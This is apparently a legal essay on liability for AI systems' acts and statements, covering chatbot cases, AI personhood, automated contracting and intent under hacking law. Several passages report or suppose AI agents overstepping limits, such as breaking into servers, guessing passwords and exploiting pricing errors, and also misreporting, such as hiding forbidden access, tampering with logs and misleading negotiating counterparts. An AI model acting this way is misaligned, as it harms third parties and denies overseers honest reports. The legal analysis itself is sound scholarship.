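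To assign liability in such a case, a court must first connect each act to the human or company behind it, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They think the law will also need "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They illustrate this with two indistinguishable twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty does wrong, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will not deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes and hand Betty her savings before a court can seize them. The law should punish the twins separately in the first case and together in the second. With AI, it may be unclear whether the right unit is a model, one copy of it, one conversation or a group of different models working together.

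One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Its owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited permissions to other AIs. The law would recognise an act as the company's only if it carried the certificate. Because AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, the manager would have a reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Badly run A-corps would lose their resources and disappear. The A-corp would pay damages from its assets, and its human owners could also be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

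Arbel and colleagues argue for penalising the AI as well as its owner by comparing the AI to a Wal-Mart employee who murders people. They say it would be absurd if a court could hold only Wal-Mart liable, because the employee knew of the plan and could have prevented the murders by not committing them. But an AI developer can change how its model behaves, while Wal-Mart did not build its employee and can't retrain them overnight. Pressure on the developer may therefore achieve much of what punishing the model is meant to achieve. Arbel and colleagues would reply that developers still can't reliably give models goals. That is true, but it also makes it less certain that a model would respond to the threat of a fine as they predict.

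The certificate also works better for contracts than for intrusions. A seller can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't present one. But the agent in the internet story entered default passwords on other people's routers, and routers that accept default passwords don't check for certificates. Preventing this would mean requiring certificates at every such point, or before an agent could obtain computing power. The argument that bad A-corps will disappear has a similar gap. It assumes that they pay for the harm they do, but an A-corp that hides its part in an intrusion keeps its money and survives.

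### Who pays if the AI is a person

An A-corp is a legal person with AI managers, but in a 2017 resolution the European Parliament suggested making the machine itself a legal person. These "electronic persons" would have been responsible for repairing the damage they caused, but Parliament later abandoned the idea. In an example from the Law Commission, a household robot seriously injures an infant although its makers took every precaution. Personhood can look attractive in such a case because the infant may otherwise have no one to sue.

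Making the robot a legal person would not be enough to compensate the child. The robot would also need money, and a court would need a basis for holding it liable, either a standard of care for robots or strict liability. A legislature willing to impose strict liability could impose it on the manufacturer, which already has assets.

Lawmakers could also rule out personhood by statute. Liability would stay with developers, deployers and users, as it is now, and the infant would be no better off. The drafters would have to decide whether the ban covered only the AI system or also a company managed by AI systems (an A-corp). A ban providing only that an AI system is not a person might not cover an A-corp, because the legal person there is the company. Delaware's corporate law blocks the simplest version of an A-corp because it requires a corporation's directors to be human.

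A common fear is that personhood would let companies shift blame to a party with no assets. Air Canada has already tried and failed to treat its chatbot as a separate entity responsible for its own statements. Suppose a software company moves its coding agent into an entity that owns $50,000, and the agent then destroys customer records worth $5 million. If only the entity is liable, the customers recover one per cent of their loss. If the company is liable too, they are slightly better off than before. The danger therefore comes from letting the new legal person replace the existing defendants, which a statute can prohibit.

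A business can already limit its liability without AI personhood by setting up a subsidiary with few assets to deploy the agent. To hold the parent company liable, customers then have to show that it was itself at fault or persuade a court to disregard the separation between the two companies. AI personhood would make this arrangement cheaper and easier to repeat for every agent the business runs.

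The usual reply is that the law could require each AI person to hold a minimum sum or carry insurance, so that victims would be paid up to the limit. But the law can also require the deployer to insure the agent, just as it requires motorists to insure cars without making the cars persons, and this weakens the case for personhood. Either way, a human or a company pays the premium. Insurance could even undermine the A-corp, whose managers are supposed to behave well because they might lose resources they need. If an insurer covers the whole loss, that incentive weakens, unless the policy leaves part of the loss with the A-corp or the premium rises sharply after a claim.

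A minimum sum also has to be available when the harm occurs. An agent could spend most of its money on services before it causes any damage, so the law would have to prevent it from spending the reserve. Insurance avoids that problem, but the insurer has to know what it is insuring. If the agent copies itself or hires another company's agent, the policy may cover only the original agent.

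## Statements and promises made by AI systems

A chatbot is not a legal person, so when it misinforms a customer or agrees to a deal, the law must either attribute its words to a person, usually the company that runs it, or treat them as having no legal author. Since 2024, judges in Canada and Germany have held companies responsible for what their systems generated, while a Chinese court found that a chatbot's promise was not binding on anyone.

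### Air Canada's bereavement fares

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offers reduced fares to bereaved relatives. Its chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund within a week. The airline refused, although one of its staff later admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words".

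In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, member Christopher Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 (C$812.02 with interest and fees) in damages for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it.

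As far as the decision shows, the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity came from Rivers, not the airline. Air Canada had argued, without giving a reason, that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that "in effect" this made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The argument he recorded is even stranger than his paraphrase, because it would also free the airline from responsibility for what its human staff tell customers.

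That reply settles whose statement it was, but a company can take reasonable care and still make a false statement. Rivers based the finding on care mostly on what Air Canada had failed to explain, such as why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also provided no information about how the chatbot worked. Another company that accepted its chatbot's statements as its own could still defend the claim by producing records of thorough testing.

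The decision gives modest support to any general rule, because it does not bind courts, an employee represented the airline, and the airline relied on contract terms that it never produced. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Rivers did not find that anyone had promised Moffatt the discount, but awarded him the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare, which is roughly what the chatbot had described.

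### Google's AI summaries

Google had a better argument than Air Canada that its AI's statements were not its own. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, while Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, draw on other people's web pages to describe third parties.

In January 2026, somebody searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI overview began with "Yes", followed by claims that the shop was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and linked the publisher to unrelated companies. One of its cited sources was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher and concerned a different business. The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google and then sought an injunction.

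Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), held on 28 May that Google's AI overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly liable for them. German law distinguishes someone who causes an infringement directly from someone who contributes to another person's. The country's highest civil court usually puts search engines in the second group, so they have to act only after someone alerts them to an obvious infringement. Google argued that it belonged in that group because it automatically displayed third-party information, but the Munich court rejected this argument.

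The judges' two main reasons were that the overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and that it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The judges repeatedly used agentive language, describing the AI as processing the material independently, but this counted against Google, because the more the system added to its sources, the less Google could attribute the result to them. They treated the additions as Google's because Google had introduced the system and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

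The court also noted that, under Google's approach, the publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the false claims, and Google would have to act only if the falsehood was obvious. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links, but the judges compared them to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A newspaper's publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, and the overviews carried no warning that they might be unreliable.

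In a second passage, the court weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publisher's reputation. Some of the claims counted as opinions, which German law protects strongly. But the judges gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced these opinions, they expressed no person's conviction, and offering the overviews was mainly a commercial activity. Google is thus responsible as a speaker but has less protection than speakers usually get. The two rules are compatible because liability protects the person whom a statement harms, whatever its author believed, while freedom of opinion mainly protects people who hold opinions. The argument is weaker where an editor has designed a system to express the editor's own views.

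Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary. Courts could still reject the theory, because this was a preliminary injunction and So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported in June that Google was set to appeal. The publisher also had less to prove than Moffatt, because an injunction of this kind requires no proof of fault, so the court did not have to decide whether Google had been careless. The court refused to ban two of the statements, one of which did not appear in either overview.

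### Speech or part of a product

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the app's developer, which argued that the First Amendment protected the characters' output because users have a right to receive speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court for the Middle District of Florida, declined to hold at that early stage of the case that the output was speech.

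She also allowed product liability claims to continue, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas or expressions in its conversations. A claim that the app failed to check users' ages is allowed under that distinction. A claim about training a character to express love is harder to classify, because the design choice is to make certain sentences more likely. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed either ruling and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

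Treating output as part of a product changes what a claimant has to prove. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had made a statement to him, but Garcia did not have to show that the company had made one to her son. The product approach suits harm from a pattern of conversation better than it suits a claim that someone relied on a false statement about a fare.

### A promise of 100,000 yuan

In June 2025 a Chinese user called Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated that the information was correct and generated an offer of 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang gave it details from the university's website, it acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

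He lost in December 2025, and neither side appealed. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), so accounts of it depend on the court's announcement and press reports. A promise binds someone in Chinese law only if it is a declaration of that person's intent. A detailed report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), lists the court's four reasons for finding no such declaration by the company:

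1. AI is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's messenger, agent or representative.
2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intention.
3. Social attitudes and trading habits did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
4. Nothing showed that the company had outwardly agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

Liang's claim for the false information failed too. The court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so he had to prove fault. It held that a provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had posted warnings on its welcome page and in the chat window, and had used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. Liang said he had missed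 a chance to apply to the university, but he offered no evidence of any loss.

Rivers and the Hangzhou judges both denied that a chatbot could be responsible for what it said, yet Moffatt won and Liang lost. One explanation is that Rivers and the judges applied different kinds of rule. For misrepresentation, Moffatt needed a misleading statement and a person responsible for it. Rivers ruled out the chatbot, which left only Air Canada, and the airline's intentions did not matter. A promise, however, requires somebody to intend to be bound. Once the judges had ruled out the chatbot's intention, Liang had to rely on the company's, and nobody at the company had thought about paying him. The Australian tax office was not bound by its own letter in *Pintarich* for a similar reason, because the officer who sent it had reached no conclusion.

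But the chatbot's lack of a will probably did not decide Liang's case. The third and fourth reasons would defeat a claim over the same promise even if the law recognised AI systems as agents. A human receptionist who promised a caller 100,000 yuan if an answer turned out to be wrong would probably not bind an employer either. Liang also could not prove that the false information had caused him any loss, while Moffatt had paid for two flights.

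The second reason is the most useful for later cases because it depends on what the company uses the system for. An airline puts a chatbot on its website partly to tell customers its terms, so a court applying the Hangzhou reasoning could find that a refund policy given by the chatbot expressed the airline's intention. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot does not use it to announce compensation. On this view, Moffatt might also have won in Hangzhou, and a Canadian tribunal would probably have rejected Liang's claim to the 100,000 yuan.

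If courts relied on the first reason alone, a company might argue that no automated message can ever bind it, because software cannot be a messenger. Online shops conclude sales through automated messages every day, and their customers need those sales to be binding.

### Attribution in contract

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed this problem in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law is not binding until a country enacts it. It uses the term "automated system" for contracting software, which some American statutes call an "electronic agent", and defines it as a computer system that can carry out actions without a person having to review them or intervene.

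Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the steps that formed it. Article 7 governs which person each step is attributed to. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for this, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes the system's action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". Under the guide, judges should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the individual action.

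The phrase "an action carried out by an automated system" presents the system as the one acting, but this does no harm here because the same sentence then names a person. But the drafters left the word "decision" out of Article 5 to avoid implying that a system has an independent will, and the guide describes automated systems as tools without will or legal personality. Under Article 10, using such a system does not by itself excuse a party from a legal duty. California similarly bars defendants from pleading that an AI acted autonomously.

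A surprising output is still attributable to the user of the system. But under Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, the other party may not rely on an action if both the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

Suppose a hotel's booking system normally charges €400 for a room but mistakenly accepts a reservation at €4. The acceptance counts as the hotel's, but a guest who must have realised that the price was a mistake cannot hold the hotel to it. If the system mistakenly accepts €320 instead, the hotel is bound, because the guest has no reason to suspect an error. The hotel therefore bears the risk of plausible errors, which seems right, since it chose the system and can test it.

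The first condition is harder to apply to a language model because everyone who deploys one knows that it sometimes generates nonsense. A guest could argue that the hotel should have expected an absurd price eventually. The hotel would answer that it could not have expected this particular price. The outcome depends on how broadly the judge defines the unexpected action, which the article does not specify.

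The Model Law also does not cover the developer's liability. The hotel can still claim against whoever supplied the faulty system under any other law that applies. Businesses can settle some of these matters in advance by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but the Institute had not approved them as of the May 2026 draft.

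UNCITRAL's drafters considered adding a rule for determining what a party knew or intended when its system acted alone. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. The drafters left the matter to judges, and judges in Singapore had already tried a similar approach.

### Quoine and the programmer's knowledge

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency trading platform in Singapore. B2C2, a company that traded on it, used software written mainly by one of its directors, Maxime Boonen. The software set its prices from other traders' orders and could not run if there were too few of them, so Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

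In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that supplied most of the platform's orders, so those orders stopped. The platform's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

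Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knows it. In Singapore, a court can also set a contract aside if the other party did not know of the mistake but ought to have, and behaved unconscionably. Both versions require the court to examine what B2C2 knew, but no human at B2C2 was aware of the trades when the software made them.

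In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew. The software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges could trace the trades to the person who had chosen the rule behind them. They asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept an offer at 10 bitcoin, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything that he or whoever ran the program had learned before the trades.

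Boonen had chosen the price to keep the software running. Asia Law Network reports that he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which someone who had laid a trap would be unlikely to send. The majority found that he lacked the necessary knowledge, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

Lord Mance, the only dissenter, proposed adapting the rules of equity to this kind of trading, according to the Robotics Law Journal (2020). He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of these trades would have recognised at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. At 250 times the market price, the answer is obviously yes. The majority objected to any test based on what traders would have said in a hypothetical last-minute conversation, because both sides had agreed to trade through algorithms and neither had bargained for a right to review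 the results. This is a good argument about ordinary losses, since people who automate their trading accept that some trades will go badly, but it is less clear that they also accept trades no sane person would have made.

The majority's method works because Boonen had typed in the number that caused the dispute. The judges described deterministic software as giving the same output for the same input and as doing only what its programmer told it to do. Both descriptions were true of B2C2's software, but a language model can fit the first without fitting the second. With its random element switched off, it may give the same reply to the same prompt every time, although no engineer chose that reply or could have predicted it. The programmer's knowledge was relevant because a person had chosen the rule, and when a model learns its behaviour from millions of documents, often no one has chosen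 the rule behind a particular price.

An agent that plans adds a further difficulty because it can act on information that no person involved has. Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI agent three weeks to buy components as cheaply as possible. On the ninth day the agent finds a supplier whose website lists a box of 500 parts at the price of a single part. Its working notes record that the price is probably an error, and it orders 2,000 boxes. The model's developer has never heard of the supplier, and the manager who set the task did not know about this price. If the court considers only what those people knew when they built the system or set the task, the manufacturer can hold the supplier to the price, although it could not have done so if a human buyer had written the same note.

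The part of the Singapore test that covers the person running the program could still help the supplier. If the agent sends daily summaries and the manager reads about the suspicious price before the order goes through, the manager knows of the mistake and has allowed the agent to exploit it. If the manager never opens the summaries, the supplier can argue that the manager ought to have known, but would also have to show unconscionable conduct by someone who did nothing. Article 8 of the Model Law is easier for the supplier to satisfy because it requires only that the manufacturer should have known. Even so, this would be harder to prove against a manufacturer that received no summaries than against one that did, so a court would have to consider whether it was reasonable to let an agent spend money for three weeks without any reports.

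## Intent, knowledge and wanting

In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges could examine what the programmer knew, because he had chosen the price that caused the dispute. Many other wrongs also depend on what someone intended or knew, but an AI agent may do something harmful when no human intended or foresaw anything like it.

American lawyers often use four levels of mental state from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws. A person acts with purpose if they aim to cause a result, and with knowledge if they are practically certain it will happen. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if they should have noticed the risk but did not. Wanting is not one of the four, so a bookkeeper who breaks into a payroll system to keep their job still intends to break in, even if they hate doing it.

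Suppose a toy wholesaler gives an AI agent two weeks to put together "a full picture of the market". The agent finds a login page on a rival's server, tries passwords until one works, and copies the rival's price list and customer records. The wholesaler's manager first hears of this from the rival's lawyer. The agent's developer knew from tests that the model sometimes guessed passwords and had put a warning in the documentation, which the manager never read. The rival spends $400,000 on investigation and repairs and seeks compensation.

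### Hacking law without a human hacker

If a human employee had done this, the employee would probably have committed a crime under the CFAA, the American hacking law at issue in the Perplexity case. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a rogue agent may have no malicious intent and may simply pursue its goal by methods nobody authorised. A lack of malice would not excuse the employee, because the CFAA requires intentional access, not malice. But hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*), and no human intended this one.

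Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified about this problem at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI agents being tested had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident. The result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt", according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

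Ohm's substitution shows how closely the conduct matches a crime, but it also adds a mind, which the reports do not contain. A jury can infer from an employee's conduct that the employee knew the access was unauthorised. Ohm acknowledges that autonomous systems raise hard questions for criminal statutes that depend on human intent, as reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

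Justice Department guidance, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. The wholesaler's manager did not know that the server existed. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for such hacks under the present statute. But if the agent logged in to the rival's server every night, and the manager found out on the eighth day and let it continue, a prosecutor could argue that the later logins were intentional access by a person.

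Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could claim ignorance, and that after several incidents a repetition is at least "knowing". But a developer that has read about earlier break-ins knows only that its agents might break in somewhere. That awareness of a risk may be enough for recklessness, but it is not knowledge that a particular agent is entering a particular server. A railway company can be almost certain that its trains will kill somebody in the next ten years, but few people would say that it kills that person knowingly. Kajunju's argument would be stronger if the developer could make a more specific prediction, for example because its model had guessed passwords in nine out of ten tests on similar servers.

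Robert Morris's conviction under the CFAA seems to contradict this, but Morris intended to access other people's computers. In 1988 he released a program written to spread to them, and it accidentally disabled part of the early internet. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that some people have asked how the recent AI intrusions are any different. One difference is that nobody in the wholesaler's case chose the access.

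LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested Congress amend the CFAA so that consumers could sue developers and deployers for losses when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. The CFAA already allows some victims to sue, so a new right would help the wholesaler's rival only if it covered businesses and did not require proof that a human intended the access. Ohm also recommended strict liability for serious physical injury and death and, Liu reports, for damage to critical infrastructure. Those categories would not cover a stolen price list.

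Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy called the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley says it would also make clear that AI companies can face criminal penalties for hacking, as can anyone who uses an agent to commit crimes. If the penalty for users applies only when crime is their aim, prosecutors would still have to prove intent. The recklessness rules would change the law more, because a claimant would have to prove only that the defendant knew of the risk and ignored it.

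### The case for artificial intentionality

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can instead treat what an AI system does as intentional without deciding that the system has a mind or making it a legal person. Any liability would fall on the people and companies behind the system.

They first identify three functions of intent in law. In contract, it separates binding commitments from mere talk. Their example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, in which a man claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. In criminal law, intent allocates blame by distinguishing deliberate wrongs from accidents. In tort, it marks conduct as especially risky, so people who cause harm intentionally face broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages.

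Their argument then has three steps:

1. Courts infer intent from conduct, because nobody can observe another person's mind directly.
2. AI agents now behave in the ways from which courts infer intent. They persist, adapt to obstacles and take the initiative.
3. A court may therefore treat an agent's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule, if doing so serves the function that intent has in that rule.

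Courts infer intent from conduct differently in contract and criminal cases. In the farm case, only outward appearance mattered, so a secret joke made no difference. In a criminal trial, conduct is evidence of a mental state, and the defendant can rebut it with other evidence. Gervais and Nay cite *Morissette v. United States* (1952) to show that juries infer intent from circumstances. Joseph Morissette had taken spent bomb casings from a military range, and said he thought the government had abandoned them. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial judge had presumed intent from the taking and had not let the jury consider his explanation. The case therefore supports the view that a defendant's actual mental state matters.

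Gervais and Nay also point to companies, which have no minds but can commit crimes. Courts convict companies by attributing to them what employees knew or intended, sometimes combining the knowledge of several people. In the wholesaler's case there is no such human knowledge to attribute.

Two experiments support the claim about how AI agents behave. In one, an agent had to build a small web service with a login system in a test environment with problems such as missing software, blocked files and corrupted settings. In fifty trials it never switched goals, and it hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It succeeded most often when all four types of problem occurred together, apparently because this forced it to abandon its first approach completely, for instance by changing programming language.

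In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in a hundred sessions. One was instructed to minimise cost and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect intellectual property. They reached agreement every time, and regularly misled each other, for example by citing budget limits that were not in their instructions. The AI coding tool Claude Code designed and ran both experiments and did the initial evaluation, with little human steering, so they were not very independent tests of AI behaviour.

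The server experiment shows that an agent can persist in a goal its user has set. A break-in is usually a means to such a goal, and a court would need to know whether the agent chose that means despite having information that it was forbidden. Neither experiment tested this, because neither offered a forbidden shortcut. A better test would place a poorly protected server within the agents' reach, tell half of them that they may use it and half that they may not, and compare how often each group enters it and whether they report doing so. Hiding the forbidden visits would resemble guilty knowledge much more closely than persistence does. Some evidence of this kind already exists. Liu reports that Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told the Senate hearing that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had spent days trying to conceal their cheating and had tried to interfere with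 logs.

Norm Ai, the company that Nay founded, offers a second kind of evidence in *AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*, which reports average "intentionality scores" for Anthropic's models. Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024, scored 7.39, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 9.48. The scores come from domain experts, who rated autonomy, goal persistence, signals of reliance or assent, and how far the system departed from its prompt while still pursuing an intelligible objective. Norm Ai does not state the scale, the number of raters or the tasks.

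Without this information, the scores are very weak evidence. If the scale ends at ten, a small model from early 2024 already scored most of the way to the top, which would suggest that raters gave high marks to almost any fluent system. Haiku was the smallest model in its family and Opus the largest in its own, so the difference between their scores may reflect size as well as progress over time. Norm Ai also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says it is building the legal infrastructure for an economy run largely by AI agents.

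Even if agents behave purposefully, a court still needs a reason to call their conduct intentional. Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors: the agent's autonomy, its persistence, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is, and where the deployer uses it. Autonomy and persistence are plausible signs of purpose, but the other three are reasons to hold somebody liable. Opacity, for example, does not make a system more purposeful. It may justify presuming fault when a company controls a system and cannot explain what it did, but a judge could presume fault without calling anything intentional.

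Gervais and Nay would focus criminal liability on people who deployed an agent despite knowing of a serious risk, or who deliberately avoided testing it, rather than on the machine. They also think treatment can vary by doctrine, so the same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. The CFAA makes this hard because, as the appeal judges noted in the Perplexity case, its words must have the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If the agent's access counted as the wholesaler's intentional access in the rival's lawsuit, it would also have to count in a prosecution.

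Inferring an agent's mental state could also help the company that ran it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports Anthropic's July 2026 disclosure that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. According to Techdirt, some of the prompts described the environment as a simulation, but because of a configuration error it was not one. A court that inferred intent from the models' conduct would also have to consider those prompts, and might conclude that the models "believed" they had not entered anyone's real system. That finding would favour Anthropic, even though the configuration error was not the models' mistake.

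### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that present AI systems lack intentions in the human sense. They warn that if liability depends on intent, people may escape liability by using AI. They therefore favour objective standards, which compare what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever the defendant was thinking. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, they would require reasonable care from those who design, maintain and implement an AI system that does the same thing. They argue that a company should not get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

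Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers what people knew or intended mainly to protect human liberty. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Without this rule, people might keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. An AI system has no such fear and no liberty to protect. If a chatbot invents a list of crimes that someone supposedly committed, Ayres and Balkin would therefore examine whether its designers chose the training material carefully, tested the system and installed reasonable filters, instead of looking for malice in the chatbot.

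This works well for compensation, but less well for punishment, because a developer or deployer might go to prison in a criminal case. Software's lack of liberty doesn't justify convicting the wholesaler's manager, who does have liberty, of intentional hacking for failing to read a manual. Ayres and Balkin apply their theory only to defamation and copyright, where the usual remedy is money.

Ayres and Balkin accept that the law may sometimes have to ascribe intentions to AI systems, by presuming that the systems intend the foreseeable results of what they do. Their disagreement with Gervais and Nay is therefore narrower than Gervais and Nay suggest when they cite the essay as an example of simply denying that AI can have intentions. Both pairs would accept a legal fiction and make people or companies pay. The main practical difference is in the evidence. The rival would need experts to interpret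 six days of logs to show that an agent acted purposefully, but it could show that the wholesaler was careless by pointing out that the manager gave the agent unrestricted internet access without reading the documentation.

Ayres and Balkin cite a rule of this kind in a December 2023 bill on securities law violations from US Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner. The bill would have removed the need to prove a guilty mental state and made the person responsible strictly liable, unless that person had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation. Under this rule, if a firm's trading agent manipulated the market, investors would not have to prove what anyone at the firm was thinking, and the firm could avoid liability by using its records to show that it had taken reasonable precautions.

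Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also focused on the people behind AI systems. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that in September 2026 he criticised human-like descriptions of AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. This is a good reply to a company whose agent carried out its instructions. But nobody told the wholesaler's agent to guess passwords, so the comparison doesn't settle whether giving it such a broad task was careless.

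### An agent's conduct as evidence against people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use an AI agent's behaviour as evidence of what humans did wrong. They treat three observable features of the system as proxies, using its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They then map the causal links between people, companies and AI systems in a diagram called an Operational Agency Graph, so that a court can divide responsibility among them.

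In Mukherjee and Chang's main example, a user asks an AI called CreatorBot for a comprehensive report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several smaller agents, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang explain why existing copyright rules may leave no one liable. The user did not do the copying. Contributory liability would require that the user knew of specific infringements, which a general request does not show. Vicarious liability would require that the user was able to supervise the ScraperBots, which may not have been the case. The developer can argue that CreatorBot is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

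In this case, a court could look for evidence on each of the three proxies. For goals, it could examine whether the developer had trained CreatorBot to value completeness above everything else, and whether the bot kept copying after websites blocked it. For predictions, it could check the logs for signs that CreatorBot had identified the material as protected before sending out the ScraperBots. For safety, it could check for a limit on bulk copying or on the number of agents CreatorBot could create. If the developer had rewarded completeness and set no limits, the graph would link most of the harm to the developer's choices. If the user had switched off a limit on copying, the user would bear more of the responsibility.

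The safety features are the best of the three proxies, because they are direct evidence of what people did or failed to do. The other two must be linked to what a person knew or intended. A prediction of infringement in CreatorBot's log shows that a human foresaw the infringement only if somebody read the log or had seen similar predictions in testing. The system's pursuit of a goal is evidence of the developer's intent if the developer deliberately trained it to pursue that goal, but if the behaviour emerged unexpectedly, it is evidence of how unpredictable the system is.

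The method is therefore more useful for negligence than for crimes of intent. It could still correct a common error, which Mukherjee and Chang describe as deflecting liability onto the nearest human, whether or not that person had any control. In the wholesaler's case, the nearest human is the manager who typed one sentence. The engineers who decided how the agent should respond to a login page are easier to overlook.

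### Statutes that avoid the question

Legislators can regulate AI conduct without deciding whether an AI system can intend anything. The California and New York safety statutes do this by comparing AI conduct with crimes such as murder or theft "committed by a human". *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns of AI agents performing actions "that would be illegal if performed by humans". Ohm makes the same kind of comparison by replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

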